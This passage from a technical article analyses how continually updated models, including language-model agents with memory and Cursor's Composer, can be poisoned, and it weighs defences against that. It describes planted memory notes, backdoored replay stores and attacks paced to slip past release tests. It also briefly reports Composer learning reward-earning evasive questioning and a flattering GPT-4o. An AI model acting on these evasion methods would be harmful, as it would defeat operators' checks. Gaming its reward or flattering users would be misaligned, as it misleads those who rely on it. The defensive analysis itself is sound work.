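The faster the data drifts, the more the delay matters. In Dasari's tests, scheduled refits came close to the online learner on loan data but fell well behind it on network intrusion data. The delay also keeps corrupted inputs from affecting users until the next version is released, a protection that an online learner lacks. If the operator finds and deletes those inputs before the refit, they do no harm.

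## Designs that combine online updates with offline retraining

Many operators want a model that adapts within hours but also want time to inspect data before its effects become permanent, so they combine online updates with slower offline work. The pair of fast and slow classifiers that Collinge and colleagues tested is a small version of this design, and larger systems may use several such measures at once.

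One false report is enough to compare the designs. The words "prize" and "invoice" have weights of 1.5 and −0.5, so the spam email containing them scores 1.0 and goes to the spam folder. The sender's accomplice then reports it as wanted mail.

### A fixed base with a small online part

The operator can freeze the batch-trained weights and let the stream change only a small added part. In the spam filter, this could be a second list of weights that starts at zero, so that

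score = base score + online score

With η = 0.1, the false report lowers the online weight of each word by 0.073 and leaves the base unchanged. Users see the same damage as they would with a single list, but the repair is easier because the operator can reset the online list to zero. The reset removes the effect of the false report, along with everything the filter has learned from honest ones.

In a neural network, freezing also protects the features that many skills share. In Hu and Duan's experiments, a pretrained network with one trainable layer had steadier accuracy under attack than a small network trained from scratch. They credit the features that the frozen part had already learned, although the two networks also worked on different image tasks. But any error in the base stays until the operator replaces the base, and the online part can learn only from what the base detects. If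 spammers start putting text inside images, a filter whose base reads only words can't adapt.

The online part can also be a memory outside the weights. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, tested language-model agents that save notes about past tasks and consult them later. An attacker can plant a note through anything the agent reads. The system gives each note a score:

(expected value − λ × expected harm) / size in bytes

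A note's harm is higher if it comes from outside, resembles an instruction or lacks support from other sessions. When the agent kept every note and favored recent ones, planted notes succeeded 75% of the time. When it searched the whole memory, they always succeeded. With the full score, no planted notes succeeded, and peak memory use fell from 287 to 107 kilobytes. A score based on value alone left the success rate high, because attackers write notes that look useful.

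Wu and colleagues set the weights of the origin check in advance, so an attacker can't shift them by feeding the agent misleading data. But an attacker who knew how the check worked could avoid instruction-like wording or plant the same claim in several sessions.

### A limit on distance from the approved model

An operator who wants to keep updating every weight can limit how far the whole model moves. After each update, the learner measures the distance between the new weights and those of the last approved version. If it exceeds a set limit B, the learner moves the weights back to the nearest point at distance B from the approved version. Even a thousand false reports in one day can't move the weights further than that.

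This limit applies to the weights, so the change it allows in an email's score depends on how many different words the email contains. With n different words, a movement of B can change the score by at most B√n. If B = 0.5, that is 0.71 for the two-word email but 5 for an email with a hundred different words. To protect long emails, the operator needs a smaller B or a direct limit on changes in the score.

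#### A week of approvals

Suppose the attacker uses up the whole limit every day, and the operator approves the resulting model every evening. Each approved model becomes the base for the next day. With B = 0.5, the two-word email can fare as follows:

| Poisoned days approved | Largest distance from the original base | Lowest score | Probability of spam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 73% |
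| 1 | B = 0.5 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 2 | 2B = 1.0 | −0.41 | 40% |
| 7 | 7B = 3.5 | −3.95 | 2% |

At η = 0.1, six false reports are enough to reach the limit on the first day. Reaching it on the seventh day takes about 135, because a report moves the weights less when the model's prediction is already close to its label. The calculation leaves out honest reports, which would pull the weights back.

The attacker needs two approved days of poison to get the email into the inbox. If the operator had rejected every poisoned model and returned each time to the approved one, the score could never have fallen below 0.29. After n wrong approvals the bound is nB, so the limit guarantees little unless the approval test reliably rejects poisoned models.

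Late detection increases the harm faster than it increases the distance. Suppose harm is proportional to the model's distance from the original base at the end of each day. If the base never moves, the total over L days is at most LB. If the base moves every day, the total can reach

B + 2B + … + LB = BL(L + 1)/2

The total is 28B after one week and 105B after two, so doubling the time to detection nearly quadruples it. With a fixed base, the totals are 7B and 14B.

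The operator could also limit the filter's distance from a version that staff examined thoroughly a month ago, to 2B for example. The worst distance after a week then falls from 7B to 2B. But both limits slow learning from legitimate data. If a new kind of spam requires the filter to move 6B, the daily limit delays full adaptation by at least six days, and the added limit prevents it until the next thorough review.

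#### Penalties on distance

Many continual-learning methods, including those that Hu and Duan analyze, use a penalty on distance instead of a fixed limit. For a single number with a squared loss and a penalty of strength H, the update is

new value = (data + H × old value)/(1 + H)

This is the average-tracking learner with η = 1/(1 + H), so H = 99 gives a learning rate of 0.01. The penalty slows the model's updates, but a large enough input can still move the model any distance.

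The operator can instead measure the penalty from the approved base, which stays fixed during the day. Suppose H = 1, 5% of the data pull towards D, and the model settles each day before approval. It is then 0.025D from the truth on the first day, 0.0375D on the second and 0.0496D on the seventh. Without a penalty it would settle at 0.05D, so the penalty offers almost no protection after a week of approvals.

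### Testing a candidate before release

With a release test, the false report first affects a candidate model that is not yet in use. The operator tests the candidate on trusted data, releases it if it passes, and otherwise discards it before the report can affect users.

A single false report changes the model too little to fail such a test, and an attacker can keep each day's damage small enough to pass. Suppose the test rejects any candidate whose accuracy is more than 1 percentage point below that of the version in use. If an attacker lowers accuracy by 0.9 points a day, every candidate passes and the model loses 6.3 points in a week. As with trial updates, the operator can catch this by also comparing each candidate with an older version.

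A test that misses most poisoned candidates might still stop a long attack. If it has an independent 20% chance of catching each one, seven daily candidates in a row have a 21% chance of all passing. But the chances are rarely independent, because the operator usually reuses the same trusted set. If that set contains no email with both "prize" and "invoice", the test may miss the attack on all seven days.

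Cursor's release test for Composer uses several sets of evaluations, including the company's own CursorBench, but Jackson and colleagues don't say how large a regression would block a release. Engineers noticed through monitoring that Composer had begun to avoid risky edits by asking questions, so the release test apparently hadn't stopped the change.

#### Why operators can't simply wait

An operator could hold data back for a week to give the test more time, but this conflicts with how Cursor trains its models. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the training method, policy gradient, needs examples of what the current version does. Once the weights change, the old examples describe a different model. Jackson and colleagues give the same reason for their five-hour cycle and add that training on older data would be more likely to push a behavior past the point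 where it helps.

Cursor can therefore delay a release for testing, but a long delay to inspect the data would make it less useful. Such a delay matters less for a spam filter, because an email's correct label doesn't depend on which version of the filter sorted it.

### Replay of older data

In replay, the operator keeps a store of older examples and mixes some of them into each update. If the store is clean, it pulls the model back towards what it knew before the false report. In the average-tracking learner, suppose a share r of training inputs comes from the store. If ε is the corrupted share of the stream and s is the corrupted share of the store, the learner settles at

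((1 − r)ε + rs) × D

If half the inputs come from a clean store and 5% of the stream is contaminated, the error is 0.025D instead of 0.05D. But replay also halves the learner's response to real changes. If the correct value moves by D, the learner's estimate moves only 0.5D until the operator refreshes the store.

#### Replay compared with full retraining

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested replay on language models using web pages collected in 114 batches, which it treats as months, from May 2013 to July 2024. Each model trained on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on equal amounts of text for each later month. In the most successful version, half of the training for each later month used new pages and the rest used pages spread evenly over all earlier months. The learning rate also started each month from a lower peak than the month before.

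They compared this with seven models trained from scratch, about one every two years. The table gives results for models with three billion parameters. The three middle columns compare each method with a single model trained on all the months. They show how much higher the method's log-perplexity (average surprise per token) was, so lower is better. The last column gives average accuracy on 22 general tests.

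| Method | Tokens in total | Older months | Current month | Future months | General tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New data only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 | 49.6% |
| Penalty on changed outputs | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 | 49.6% |
| Penalty on changes to important weights | 440 billion | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 | 49.0% |
| Half replay, falling peak rates | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 | 49.3% |
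| Retraining every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 50.6% |

On data from older months, replay nearly matched retraining with 2.6 times less computation. Training on new data alone caused substantial forgetting, with a value of 0.082, or about 8.5% higher perplexity. Penalties on change, which resemble the distance limits above, did much less than replay to prevent forgetting.

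Part of replay's advantage comes from how the models were compared, because the retrained model could be up to two years old when tested, whereas the replay model was never more than a month old. When Li and colleagues compared lower-compute continual models with retrained models trained on the same amount of text up to the same date, retraining still did better.

Replay also did worse on subjects that change quickly. For documentation of PyTorch, a newer programming library, the excess for current versions was 0.070 with replay, 0.057 with retraining and −0.002 with new data only. For NumPy, an older library, the figures were 0.039 with replay, 0.008 with retraining and 0.070 with new data only. An operator who needs current knowledge of a field that changes quickly may therefore prefer less replay, but this leaves fewer clean old examples to counter poisoned data.

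#### When poison enters the store

Li and colleagues did not test attacks, but their replay rule shows how long poisoned data could stay in training. The tenth month's pages make up half of that month's training, then return in small amounts in all 104 later months, which adds up to another 1.24 months' worth of training. If some of those pages were poisoned, the model would train on them more after that month than during it.

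Replay can turn a burst of false reports into steady contamination. Suppose a store holds 1,000 examples, 100 of them from such a burst, and the learner draws half its inputs from the store. Even though the stream is clean again after the burst, the learner's error settles at 0.05D and stays there as long as the false examples remain in the store. Without replay, the error would have faded to zero.

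The rule for filling the store determines how much poison enters and how long it stays. If the store always holds the latest 1,000 inputs, a whole burst of poisoned inputs enters, and the next 1,000 clean inputs replace it. If it holds a random sample of 1,000 from all inputs so far, a burst of 100 after 10,000 clean inputs fills about ten places, and its share slowly falls as more clean inputs arrive. If it reserves equal space for every class, a few false examples of a rare class could fill most of that class's places. A simple precaution is to keep new inputs out of the store for longer than the operator usually takes to discover an attack.

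Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, attacked a replay store directly. Their network learned to recognize attacks in computer traffic in four successive stages. Replay raised its accuracy from 0.5% to more than 99.9%, but when they flipped labels in the store, accuracy fell back to 0.5%. In this test, the store held 1% of the data.

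In another test, Ariffin and colleagues planted a backdoor in the stored examples, using unusual network packet timing as the trigger. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but 95% to 100% of the traffic with the trigger got past the detector. This model might well have passed a release test that measured only accuracy. An attacker would need access to the store, or a way to get chosen examples into it, to do the same to a real detector.

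Stored examples can do unusual harm because the network trains on them repeatedly. *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2022) notes that a network is most likely to overfit the examples in its store, so wrong labels there cause a severe loss of performance. A smaller store makes the overfitting worse because the network trains on each example more often.

Some methods replace the store with a second network that generates imitations of old data. This avoids keeping users' records, but the imitations can be no better than the data the network learned from. In *PACOL*'s (2023) experiments, flipping 1% of labels significantly damaged performance on the attacked task, and generated replay was more vulnerable than penalty methods. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021) reports that backdoors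 worked against both kinds of method with 1% of the training data poisoned, even when people couldn't see the trigger in the images.

Replay helped Hu and Duan's classifier during occasional attacks, but their setting was more favorable. The attacker altered only the current block of data, so the stored examples stayed clean. Hu and Duan suggest that these examples kept the model from drifting all the way in the attacker's direction.

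### Saved versions and rollback

If the operator saves a version of the model every evening and discovers a false report the next day, rolling back to the last version saved before the report arrived completely removes its effect on the weights. The rollback also removes everything the model has learned from honest reports since that save. The operator can recover this learning by training the restored version on the stored stream, but only after deleting any false reports, because training on them again would bring back the damage.

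Rollback requires a version saved before the attack began. If the operator keeps one version for each of the last seven days and discovers an attack that began ten days ago, every saved version is poisoned. With the same storage, the operator could keep versions that are roughly 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 days old. The 16-day-old version would be clean, but restoring it would lose six more days of learning than restoring a version saved just before the attack.

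Hu and Duan propose an automatic rollback that goes back only two blocks. This limits storage and suits sudden, large attacks, but it can't undo an attack discovered a month later.

If a burst of bad data has entered the replay store or shifted the reference values of a validation filter, the operator has to restore those as well as the weights. Otherwise the restored model will start learning from the bad data again. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within about a day partly because that model wasn't also learning online. With a model that learns online, the operator has to pause updates before the rollback and keep them paused until the source of the bad data is under control.

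### Replacement by a batch-trained model

If the operator replaces the online model every week with one trained offline, a chain of wrong approvals can't last longer than a week, so the online model can't move more than 7B from the last replacement. With monthly replacement, the limit is 30B.

As with any retraining, the replacement is free of the false report's influence only if it starts from clean weights and someone has removed the report from its training data. The operator also has to compare the replacement with the online model, because a large difference may come from either poisoned data or drift.

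Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the same openly available checkpoint it used for Composer 2. Restarting from an outside checkpoint discards any poison that later training put into the weights. It doesn't help if the new training reuses poisoned data, or if the checkpoint itself contains a backdoor.

### Systems in use

Operators' own accounts describe very different gaps between learning from users and releasing the result.

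| System | Time between updates | Test before release | Failures described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monolith, ByteDance, 2022 | About a minute for entries on users and items, a day for the other weights | None described | Server crashes that lose up to a day of updates |
| Tab, Cursor, 2025 | 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step | None described | None described |
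| Composer, Cursor, 2026 | About 5 hours | Several evaluations, including CursorBench | Two unwanted behaviors that earned reward |

#### Monolith

Monolith, ByteDance's recommendation system, saves its training servers' state once a day. Liu and colleagues chose this interval with crashes in mind. If a model is spread over 1,000 servers and each has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, one fails about every ten days. With 15 million daily users, each failure loses one day of feedback from about 15,000 of them. Liu and colleagues had expected to need more frequent saves, but saw almost no loss of quality with daily ones.

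That calculation doesn't carry over to poisoning, because a crash affects an arbitrary thousandth of the users, while an attacker picks a target. To undo an attack on the whole model, ByteDance would have to discard a day or more of learning for everyone. The separate update intervals also complicate a rollback. The training servers send the serving machines every user or item entry that has changed since the last transfer. If engineers restored only the serving machines, a poisoned entry would return in the first transfer after new activity changed it on the training servers.

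Monolith can also train in batches, and engineers use this mode when they change the model's design. But the batch data come from the same queue of examples as the online updates, so a logging fault or a false click would reach both. Retraining would remove the effect of the bad examples only if someone deleted them first.

Two of Monolith's memory-saving features may also give some protection. It ignores users and items that have appeared only a few times, and it deletes entries that have been inactive for a set period. A new fake account would therefore have little effect at first, and its entry would eventually expire. However, its clicks would still have changed the entries of the items it promoted. ByteDance tested neither feature against an attack.

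#### Tab

Jain reports that online training produced a version of Tab that made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. He also gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The average reward for a suggestion is therefore positive only if users accept it more than 25% of the time.

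These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much false feedback would change the model's behavior. Suppose honest users accept a certain suggestion 20% of the time. Its average reward is −0.05, so training teaches the model not to show it. If an attacker's accounts receive 10% of these suggestions and accept all of them, the acceptance rate rises to 28% and the average reward to +0.03, so training encourages the suggestion. With the attacker's accounts still accepting every suggestion, any share above 6.25% would make the average reward positive.

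Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day, so few attackers could supply that share for common code, but they might for a little-used library, where a few accounts could make up most of the activity. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and neither of its posts on online training mentions hostile users.

### Tests under attack and under drift

Researchers have tested attacks on most of these designs separately, but the largest experiments and operators' accounts cover only drift, ordinary use or equipment failure.

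| Design | Evidence without an attacker | Evidence under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed base, small online part | Wu and colleagues, changing tasks | Hu and Duan, one trainable layer; Wu and colleagues, planted notes |
| Penalty on distance | Li and colleagues, 114 months of web pages | Hu and Duan, proofs and image tests |
| Fixed limit B with daily approval | Apparently none | Apparently none |
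| Replay | Li and colleagues | Hu and Duan, clean store; Ariffin and colleagues, poisoned store |
| Release test | Jackson and colleagues, live users | Apparently none for repeated releases |
| Rollback | Liu and colleagues, server failures | Hu and Duan, ten bad blocks in a hundred |

No published study appears to test attacks on a complete system, with online updates, a release test and rollback, over many releases. Results for the separate parts can't show how the whole system would perform, because the parts affect one another. For example, a poisoned replay store can undo a rollback, and a weak release test can turn a bound of B into 7B. A realistic experiment would let the attacker see each released version and change the data for the next one. It would also have to run for longer than the operator usually takes to detect an attack, since a test of a single release can't show the damage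 from repeated approvals.
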